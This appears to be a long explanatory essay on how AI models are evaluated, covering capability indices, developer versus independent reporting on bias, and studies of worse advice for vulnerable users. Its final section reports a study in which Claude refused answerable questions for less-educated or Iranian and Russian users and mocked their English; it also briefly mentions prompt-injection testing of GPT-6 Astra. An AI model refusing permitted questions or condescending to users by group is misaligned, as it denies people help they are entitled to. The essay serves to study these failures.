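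Under the formula, a model at 169 on the merged scale should score about 87% on WeirdML, and a model at 174 about 91%. Both should score above 99% on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark can no longer separate them. The merged scale can still separate models after individual tests become too easy, provided that somebody keeps adding harder ones.

One weakness of the index is that assumptions in the statistical model determine its intervals, so a ten-point rise at one end may not be the same improvement as a ten-point rise at the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ for this reason. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. The 59 benchmarks also reflect a choice of contexts, since they include chess puzzles but neither of the HealthBench tests that OpenAI reports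 for Astra.

### How far results rise and fall together

One number can stand in for many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Researchers measure this with correlations, where 1 means that scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

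Other samples give similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) summarises a study by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on twelve tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

Part of this agreement comes from progress over time. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything, so a sample with both will show high correlations even between unrelated skills, as Epoch itself cautions. *One Capability or Many?* describes an analysis by Kearns that subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's scale, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The lower figure is probably the better guide for most buyers, who choose between models released within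 a few months of one another. Some skills may hardly be related at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, although it accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much weaker pattern that remains after the general factor is removed, in which models are good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and mathematics. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude, hence the name. The article offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may govern performance on everything (a "deep" world), or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all (a "contingent" world).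 Benchmark scores would look about the same either way, though Epoch took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Whether ability is deep or contingent matters to a deployer with an unusual task, such as a council that wants to sort letters from its tenants. If ability is deep, a high general score is good evidence that a model will handle a task no benchmark covers. If it is contingent, the score is much weaker evidence unless the developer happened to train the model on something similar.

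Even on well-tested skills, the general ranking can point to the wrong model. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A software firm that chose the overall leader would have bought the slightly weaker of the two models for its work.

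All these correlations are between tasks, not between groups of people. Three models could be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time for native English speakers, but 60%, 50% and 40% of the time for second-language speakers. The correlation between the two groups' scores would be a perfect 1, even though every model has a 30-point gap. A buyer using a general score would pick the best model for both groups, but wouldn't learn that it is wrong four times in ten for second-language speakers. The buyer needs that fact to decide whether to use any of the models or keep a human interpreter.

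The ranking of products can also differ between groups. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's product made the fewest mistakes on darker-skinned women and Face++ the fewest on darker-skinned men.

### Safety and the deployed system

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use a model. They give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious web page. The email is ordinary, and the harmful content is on the page, which the model has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails at all. They would put the main defences outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

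The same reasoning applies to error rates, which in the British police searches depended on a threshold that police chiefs chose. When a model ranks job applications, the harm from a wrongly low score depends on whether anybody reads the lowest-ranked applications, which the employer knows and the developer doesn't.

Safeguards can make a deployed system score differently from its underlying model, even on an ordinary benchmark. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered a safeguard that passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in a composite test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Evaluators who used Anthropic's developer interface got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to retry with Opus or record a failure. They could measure the model's capability or what a customer would get, and the two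 scores would differ.

Epoch's tests of models on its own work are an example of testing by a deployer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard they expect of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard, including the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No developer could have run this test, because only Epoch knows what it expects of its employees.

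Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is too narrow to support this use of their argument. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the point applies less strongly to failures such as bias. They say that studying models "makes sense" for the harm that flawed legal or medical advice does to people who rely on it. Reporting results by type of user might reveal this kind of harm. They also want third parties, rather than deployers, to lead the search for ways to misuse a model.

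Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Testing seems to divide in the same way. A model that misreads questions in Bengali will do so in every clinic that uses it, so the first clinic should not have to discover the problem for the others.

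Many deployers could not find out how well a model works in their own context. Even at Epoch, which evaluates AI professionally, Hong and colleagues found that their tasks took more work than most standard benchmarks. A dental practice has nobody to write test cases, check the right answers, recruit enough patients from each group and repeat the work for each new version. Even if every practice could afford this, they would be duplicating one another's work. The law gives duties to both developers and deployers, as a later section explains, but it doesn't supply deployers with test sets.

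Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and runs. When one of them asks about a rash, there is no hospital in between to test the model on patients like them. OpenAI is the deployer, so an argument that assigns the work to deployers assigns it to OpenAI. The company already does some of it, as its results for users under 18 show. A user study described later examines how well members of the public do with a chatbot's medical help. The reply that the developer is also the deployer seems decisive for consumer chatbots. It doesn't apply to a developer that only sells access to businesses, though the leading developers both sell access and run their own chatbots.

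### Catastrophic risks first

Someone who accepts every complaint about averages could still think that group results should wait, because skilled evaluators are scarce and some dangers threaten everyone. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would endanger people of every age and sex, in every country. Cyberattacks are a more immediate example. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Reporting results by age or sex would add little to that warning.

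As a hypothetical example, if a month of testing lowers the chance of an event that would kill 100 million people by one in 100,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average. Few breakdowns of a benchmark could match that. But if the month lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves a tenth of a life on average, and the group results might well do more good. Nobody can measure these reductions precisely enough to settle the question, so people who start with different guesses will keep disagreeing.

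General scores have a direct use in this work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the scale to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, which might happen if AI began to automate AI research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 seems to reflect similar priorities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a contents list for his review of the card. Biological, cyber and self-improvement threats come near the start of the list, followed by an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index".

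Testing by group may not take anything away from testing for catastrophic risks, since the two need different people. A virologist who can judge whether a model would help make a weapon is probably not the right person to survey patients about its medical advice, so hiring for one kind of test need not take staff from the other. The problems may also share causes. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* describes an expert report that lists both bias and loss of control over AI systems as malfunctions. A developer that finds its model behaves worse with people unlike those in its tests learns something about how the model's training carries over to new situations, which it also needs to know to assess catastrophic risks.

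All pre-release tests share one deadline and one computing budget, and the same few managers decide whether any result is alarming enough to delay the release. Each table added to a 30,000-word report also makes the page on biological weapons a little harder to find. Legislators who have spent a year getting one disclosure rule past the industry may not get a second. At a government institute with a single team of evaluators, tests by context take staff time from other tests. The largest developers can hire people for both, so their scarce resource is more likely to be attention.

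Even there, developers could report group results without cutting their work on catastrophic risks. Epoch AI points out that Google published results on nineteen benchmarks when it released Gemini 3. If benchmark scores rise and fall together as much as defenders of general scores believe, the last dozen added little information, so Google could have dropped some of them and used the time to test how well the model works for different groups of users.

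## The case for independent evaluation, and what developers report

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. For people who favour independent evaluation, that is reason enough for someone other than the developer to do the work. The developer pays for the tests, picks the groups, sees the results first and then sells the model. It can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is correct. For example, if a model does badly in three of the twelve languages tested, the developer can publish results for only the other nine, or a single average for all twelve.

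Outsiders can't tell how often developers withhold bad results, because a withheld result looks the same as a test the developer never ran. But they can measure how much developers publish about affected groups and compare it with what others publish about the same models.

### First-party and third-party reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares first-party evaluation, in which a developer tests its own model, with third-party evaluation, in which anyone else tests it, for 54 developers. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 first-party reports, each covering whatever a developer had published at a model's release, including system cards, technical papers, blog posts and press releases. They also collected 248 sources published after release. Of these, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 were entirely first-party, and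 20 came from developers that had tested their own models alongside their rivals'.

The researchers scored these reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, performance disparity, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. Bias here means harmful associations and stereotypes. Performance disparity means a model works less well for some groups than for others, which *Gender Shades* had measured. The study left out evaluations of models in particular deployments, so it covers reporting by group but not by intended use.

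Reports got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it had nothing beyond generic remarks, 1 if it said vaguely that the developer checks for the problem, and 2 if it gave a concrete result, such as a benchmark score. It got 3 if it also explained the test well enough for readers to understand or repeat it. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score on 85% of them.

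First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap remained when Reuel and colleagues controlled statistically for the developer, its country, the type of organisation and the year. It was widest for performance disparity, where the odds of a higher score were about a hundredth as large for first-party reports as for third-party evaluations.

That comparison puts developers at a disadvantage. Every release report was scored on all seven subjects, so a system card with nothing on privacy got a zero for privacy. Judging by the number of scores in each subject, an outside study was scored only on the subjects it covered.

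Of the 186 release reports, 125 had nothing of substance on bias and 121 had nothing of substance on performance disparity. The published quarterly averages imply that the 61 reports with something on bias scored about 2.1 on average, and the 65 with something on performance disparity about 2.0. So developers who report on groups usually give a concrete result, and most of the gap comes from the two-thirds of reports with nothing of substance. A better template would do little to close that gap, though a rule requiring developers to report might do more.

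The researchers' choice of sources partly explains the remaining difference in detail. They included third-party papers only if those had passed peer review, where reviewers normally ask how a test worked. Press releases don't go through that review.

A high score also doesn't mean that a test was good, because Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave and left the soundness of the tests to future work. A thorough account of a result on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that may mostly measure reasoning, could earn a 3. The figures therefore show that outsiders publish more about groups, and in more detail, but not that their findings are more accurate.

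### Scores by developer

The table gives the average scores of ten developers' release reports on the two subjects that concern groups.

| Developer | Release reports | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
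| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Third parties had published far more about some of these models than their developers had. Anthropic's own reporting averaged 0.67 on performance disparity, while 36 third-party evaluations of its models averaged 2.9. Google's averaged 1.33, compared with 3.0 for 42 third-party evaluations.

Alibaba and Mistral reported almost nothing on bias but scored higher than OpenAI for reporting performance disparity. This is probably because comparing a model's results across languages is a common way to measure performance disparity, and a developer that wants customers in many countries has good reason to publish those results. Two developers with a regional focus show the same pattern. EuroLLM, a European academic project, scored 3 on performance disparity and 0 on bias, and the Indian company Sarvam AI scored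 2 and 0, though each had only one report in the sample.

If that reading is right, developers do publish results by group when the breakdown helps to sell the model. That hardly makes them reliable reporters, because a company has much more reason to show that its model works in Hindi than to show that it gives worse answers to people who write in a low-status dialect.

### Has reporting declined?

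Reuel and colleagues concluded that first-party reporting on bias had become rarer and less detailed. Combining their quarterly averages into years, with each quarter weighted by its number of reports, gives these scores:

| Year | Release reports | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

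Bias scores fell, but performance disparity has no clear trend after 2022. The mix of developers also changed. The sample has more than four times as many reports from 2024 as from 2022, and newcomers who report little would lower the average even if no established developer had started reporting less.

Comparing successive models from the same developer avoids this problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. For those companies the decline looks real, although Google still had the highest average in the table for bias.

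The average score for bias then jumped from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Performance disparity rose from 0.55 to 0.82. Only 11 reports came out in that third quarter, so four with full marks on bias and seven with zero would be enough to produce the 1.09. One good quarter with so few reports doesn't establish a recovery, but it makes it risky to assume that reporting kept falling through 2026.

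### What developers gave as reasons

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues also conducted ten anonymous interviews, mostly about why organisations do or don't run these evaluations. One company interviewee said developers often run such tests only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another company interviewee said developers were hesitant to draw attention to risks.

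These answers directly support the case for independence. Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons. One said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations for it exist. Others mentioned a shortage of research staff and the time needed to design a new test. According to one interviewee, companies gave more attention to toxic content because they already manage it as a reputational risk, which they mostly do not do for bias and performance disparity.

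A lack of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset contains 465 third-party entries on bias and 386 on performance disparity. Some of these tests are surely poor, and developers could object that many are, but developers have also published capability scores from poor tests.

The political explanation matters most here. If companies play down bias because the subject has become unpopular, what they report will depend on public mood, and bad results will be hardest to find when the fewest people in power want to see them. Outside evaluators are freer to publish, but perhaps not as free as the case for independent evaluation requires, because a university that depends on government grants can face the same pressure.

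Ten people is a small sample, and the researchers had trouble recruiting anyone outside Europe and North America. The interviews are better evidence that these motives exist than of how common they are.

Reuel and colleagues suggest safe-harbour rules, which would protect developers from some legal consequences if they publish results in good faith. This would weaken one reason for withholding results, but competitors could still quote published results in sales pitches.

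### Model cards on Hugging Face

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them and run them on their own machines. Many release them through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and has built model cards into its pages. Some of the people who proposed the model card at Google later moved to Hugging Face.

The site offered the format, but not everyone filled it in. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of the site's cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite that study among several to show that sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often contain little.

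Chae and colleagues then looked at the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The researchers searched the cards for safety terms from a NIST list of risks and found terms about harmful bias in 183 cards (37%), compared with 288 for information security and 256 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

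Even the 37% figure probably overstates how much developers report. A card counted if it contained a single matching term, and Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Such a card would add to the total without giving a result for any group. Knowing how many of the 500 cards compare two groups of people on the same measure would settle the matter, but nobody has published that figure.

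The survey also found essentially no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance terms in its card. The developer made more difference. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. If customers demanded this information, the most popular models should have more of it, so the market doesn't seem to reward developers who supply it.

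The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to deployment. According to Reuel and colleagues, the 2024 edition covered 14 models and found uneven reporting, but it checked risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether a developer had evaluated unintentional harm. A developer could presumably get credit for this without publishing anything about a particular group, so the index is of limited use for finding out whether developers report evaluations by group.

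### OpenAI's system cards in autumn 2026

These surveys stop at the end of 2025 or the start of 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a more recent example from one of the largest developers. Its chapters on safety, health and factual errors cover the following groups and uses:

| Group or use | What OpenAI reports | Comparison with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 | How well the model keeps to rules for teenagers, in six categories | None, since other rules apply to adults |
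| Clinicians | Score on HealthBench Professional | None on the same questions |
| People in distress | Share of safe replies in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | None |
| Speakers of different languages | No separate results | None |
| Groups by sex, ethnicity or disability | No separate results | None |
| Older people | No separate results | None |

The entry on people in distress is the most elaborate. OpenAI has a program play the user and adapt to the model's replies. The testers check every reply against policy, because some problems appear only after a long exchange. They built these tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

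OpenAI chose groups that it considers vulnerable and tested whether the model treats each one safely. These tests are useful, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers and all three kinds of simulated conversation. But *Gender Shades* asked whether systems work less well for some groups than for others, and OpenAI's results can't answer that because nothing in these chapters compares groups' scores on the same test.

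OpenAI has kept to this outline since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two further models, has headings for users under 18, health and mental health, and includes a new test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same headings. Neither has a heading for bias or for languages in its chapters on safety and health. OpenAI may well run such tests without publishing them, but the original complaint still applies because readers have no way to know.

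OpenAI lets outsiders test its models on other subjects. The OpenAI card for Astra has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack Astra. It estimated that attackers would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently work with independent evaluators when they want to, but judging by the headings in these documents, they have not yet asked evaluators to test for differences between groups.

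### Evaluation by stage of life

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose an external evaluation system organised around age. They argue that developers test models with a typical adult in mind, then release them to a population in which such adults are a minority. Their examples include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and a chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave harmful weight-loss advice.

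Advocates of independent evaluation give three reasons for distrusting internal tests. Companies have an incentive to confirm that a model is ready for launch. Their testing teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. And tests before release can't detect harms that build up over months, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

Williams and Scurrell then name five characteristics of users, which they call developmental moderators, that affect how much harm a model's behaviour does:

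- Attribution capacity is how well someone understands what the system is, what it can't do and whose interests it serves.
- Self-regulatory capacity is the ability to stop using it.
- Skill-formation exposure is whether the person is still learning the skill they hand over to the machine.
- Consequence authority is how much the person can commit to on the strength of an answer, such as a payment or a course of treatment.
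- Social substitution risk is the chance that the system replaces human company.

The same false statement can do more or less harm depending on who believes it. An invented legal precedent does very little harm to a child who believes it, but a lawyer could cite it in a court filing. Williams and Scurrell set out which characteristics raise the risk at each of six stages of life, and what evaluators should measure.

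| Age | Characteristics that raise the risk | Example of what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Attribution, skill formation | What children believe the system is |
| 8–12 | Attribution, skill formation, social substitution | How often they hand over skills they are still learning |
| 13–17 | Self-regulation, skill formation, social substitution | How long they take to disengage |
| 18–25 | Skill formation, consequence authority | How their work without the model changes over time |
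| 26–64 | Consequence authority | How often they challenge wrong answers |
| 65 and over | Attribution, self-regulation, consequence authority, social substitution | How they respond to persuasive messages |

People over 65 have the most entries, yet most existing protections are for children. OpenAI's Astra card fits this complaint. Its section on teenagers weakens the charge that developers test only with adults in mind, but its chapters on safety and health have no equivalent for older people.

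The evaluation would have three tiers. In the first, programs would simulate users with particular combinations of characteristics, such as someone who understands the system poorly but controls a large bank account. In the second, experts would investigate what the programs found, with child psychologists covering the younger stages and specialists in ageing the oldest. In the third, evaluators would monitor models in use and keep a separate baseline for each age group. Longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among adolescents, a difference that a single baseline would hide.

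Williams and Scurrell would measure coverage as the share of cells in their grid that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for raising the alarm. This would fix a weakness in the 2019 model card template, which lets a developer explain away each missing group separately. An evaluator who had covered nine of 30 cells would have to report 30%. But someone has to choose the cells, and a poor test would count towards coverage as much as a good one.

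The grid also works poorly for people who are affected by a model but don't use it. One of the main examples for the over-65s is a lawsuit alleging that an insurer used an algorithm to deny elderly patients care after they left hospital. Those patients didn't use the algorithm themselves, so how well they understood it or how easily they could stop using it had no bearing on whether they were denied care. An evaluation based on the five characteristics might find nothing wrong with a model that refused older people's claims twice as often as younger people's.

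The grid also leaves out language, sex and ethnicity. It divides people by age, and a single stage covers everyone from 26 to 64.

Nobody has tested the framework yet, and Williams and Scurrell describe its five characteristics as hypotheses that need validation. Their claim about skill formation applies research on adults to people who are still learning. They warn that age can be confused with generation, since people who are 70 now have a different history with technology from those who will be 70 in 2050. The incidents they draw on come disproportionately from rich Western countries and from large organisations. Both belonged to OpenAI's network of external testers, which gave them experience of the work they propose to expand.

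### Access, usage data and the pace of releases

Independent evaluators can question a commercial model and compare its answers without the developer's help, which is enough to find many differences between groups. But they cannot see who uses the model or what those people ask. OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors on real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong, with identifying details removed. It also drew its tests for teenagers from real use. Independent evaluators have to guess what teenagers ask or pay teenagers to take part in a study.

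Outsiders cannot evaluate some subjects at all. In their survey, Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation of the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, since only developers know whom they hired and on what terms. Outsiders can evaluate performance disparity only partly. They can measure a gap between two groups, but they need the developer's figures to work out how many people it affects.

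Outsiders can download the whole of an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as they like, while the developer often can't monitor how people use the downloaded copies. So the argument that developers know their users best applies mainly to companies that run their own chatbots.

Outsiders also tend to study famous models. In the survey, Google had 42 third-party evaluations of performance disparity and Anthropic had 36, while Cohere had eight and Amazon and Baidu had none. A researcher gains more readers by finding a flaw in a well-known model, and the flaw affects more people. But a council that buys a cheaper model from a smaller company may find that nobody inside or outside the company has reported how well it works for different groups.

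Timing is another problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Peer review alone often takes longer. A careful outside study of Astra would probably appear after many readers had switched to its successor, unless the evaluators had access before release or could quickly rerun the same test on each new version.

Independent evaluators also need funding, and Williams and Scurrell insist that they must not depend financially on the companies they evaluate. They would accept a non-profit, an accredited audit firm or a government body. They cite financial auditing as a precedent, although audited companies pay their own auditors, and they acknowledge that audits can become a ritual that produces documents without assurance. Their safeguards include rotating the evaluators and protecting whistleblowers. Academic evaluators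 have a different incentive, which is to find large gaps between groups, because these are easier to publish than findings of no difference.

NIST's face recognition tests avoid several of these problems, since NIST gives famous and obscure developers the same test. It could do this because face recognition has one task and a right answer for every pair of photographs. A public body could run a similar programme for language models on a few fixed tasks, such as answering the same health questions in 20 languages, though testing open-ended conversation would take far more preparation.

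Good third-party results help only if they reach the people choosing a model. Reuel and colleagues observe that most people rely on the developer's published figures, partly because using them requires no computing. The third-party evidence in their study was spread over more than 200 papers, websites and leaderboards, and they call for a shared place to collect it. Developers could also link to such results from their system cards, but if they chose the links, they would again control which results readers saw.

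## Do average scores hide differences between users?

The audits of face-analysis software found error rates that differed by 20 or 30 percentage points between groups of people. Experiments on chatbots have been less consistent. Some found large gaps between users and others found almost none, partly because they measured different things.

A chatbot can have a high average score and still fail some users, either by giving them worse answers than everyone else or by giving everyone the same answer when their circumstances call for different ones. For example, a model might suggest that someone who wants to clear a credit card debt quickly put every spare dollar towards it. That might be fine for a person with savings, but someone with a chronic illness and no savings could then miss the rent when the next medical bill arrives. For a deployer, these failures matter most if they would change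 which model to buy, or whether to use one at all.

### Context-blind and context-aware evaluation

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared context-blind and context-aware evaluations of advice about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A context-blind evaluator sees only the question and the answer, while a context-aware evaluator also knows who asked and in what circumstances. The aim was to measure how safe the advice would be for the particular person who acted on it, counting financial, psychological and physical harm.

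They based their questions on 1,452 health posts and 1,248 finance posts from Reddit. They used language models to find the posts that asked for advice and to write general questions from them. They kept six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt and buying a home. None of the 48 questions contained anything about the person asking.

The researchers then recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice. For each theme, these professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filled in 14 characteristics for each client, such as income and debt. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Kempermann and colleagues kept three profiles for each theme and level, or 72 in all.

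A fourth model, OpenAI's o3, acted as judge. It estimated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards, then gave a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored each answer once for a generic user and again when given a client's profile. The answers were the same both times, so any difference in the scores came from the profile.

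| User's vulnerability | Score without profile | Health advice, with profile | Financial advice, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | About 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared in both subjects and all three models.

The context-blind score might still be a good average. If 70% of the people who ask a chatbot about their health had low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high, and we took 5.5 as the score for the low-vulnerability group, the mean context-aware score would be 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.95. That is almost the same as the 5 the judge gave without any profile. A developer could publish that 5 in good faith while one in ten users was getting advice that the same judge considered unsafe for them.

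These results would matter to a debt charity deciding whether to let its clients use any of the three models without an adviser present. They would not have helped anyone choose between the models, because the drop was similar for each.

### Adding facts about the user to the prompt

In the first experiment, the models received no information about the users they were advising. Real users often mention their circumstances, and a model told about the illness and the empty savings account might give better advice. If so, the gap would mostly result from questions with unrealistically little detail.

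Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. They turned the facts into sentences such as "I make about $35,000 a year" and wrote five versions of each introduction so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing. They then collected new answers from the same models.

The researchers also varied which facts came first. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the 14 characteristics by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an item more points the higher each person ranks it.

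With extra facts in the prompt, the context-aware score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind score. For users of medium vulnerability, the improvement was small, and health advice still scored about a point lower when the judge saw the user's profile. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect of disclosure minimal, which seems a little harsh, since five facts closed about half the gap for the most vulnerable users.

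The users' and professionals' lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance, and using one list rather than the other made no significant difference to the scores. This suggests that the remaining gap does not come from people leaving out what matters.

A more likely reason is that five facts are too few. The judge had all 14 characteristics, and the highly vulnerable clients were at risk because of how their problems combined. A prompt that gives someone's debts and income may still leave out that they live alone and can't use online banking. Alternatively, the models may have had enough information and failed to use it. A prompt containing the whole profile would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment stopped at five facts, on the reasonable assumption that few people volunteer more in an opening question.

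The gap could be larger or smaller in ordinary use. The users said what they would disclose, and people don't always do what they say. The experiment also covered only a single question and answer, whereas a chatbot can ask about someone's savings before advising them, or remember an illness from last month's conversation.

### How far to trust the judge

The main weakness of both experiments is that nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge this. They refined o3's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they argue that finding the same pattern for three models in two subjects is some evidence that its scores were reliable. But o3 produced all of those scores, so a fault in its judging could have affected every result in the same way.

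A profile of a highly vulnerable client is a list of misfortunes, and the judge model may give any advice for that client a lower score after reading it. The researchers could have tested for this by having the model score advice that an experienced nurse or debt adviser had written for the same client. If the expert's advice also scored 3, the score would reflect the client's situation more than the quality of the advice.

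In the second experiment, the judge had the same profiles as before, but its scores for highly vulnerable users rose by nearly a point when the models received more facts and could adapt their answers. The scores therefore depended at least partly on the advice, unless the judge rewarded answers just for repeating details from the profile.

The researchers had already recruited professionals to write the profiles and could have asked some of them to rate a sample of answers, although these raters would have needed training before they agreed with one another on a seven-point scale. Without that check, the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Few financial advisers would deny that standard advice is riskier for poor and isolated clients, but the true drop could be one point or three. The three profiles at each level don't represent the people who use chatbots, so nobody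 can work out from this study how many users are affected.

### Education, English and country of origin

In an older experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models answer differently when told something about the user (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*). They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

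On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse when the user's biography described someone who had little education or spoke English as a second language. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy also fell, but GPT-4's drop for less educated users was so small that it could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were also non-native speakers.

Country alone made less difference. When the biographies described highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for all of them. Claude did worse for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, and better for the Chinese users than it did with no biography. When the biographies described people with little education from the same countries, all three models did significantly worse on the science questions. An evaluator who compared only highly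 educated users across countries would have missed this problem in GPT-4 and Llama 3.

The models differed most in how often they declined to answer.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, including some imitations of broken English. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. In other cases Claude politely declined because the subject seemed outside the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly when somebody else asked. It also refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including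 nuclear power, women's health and the September 11 attacks.

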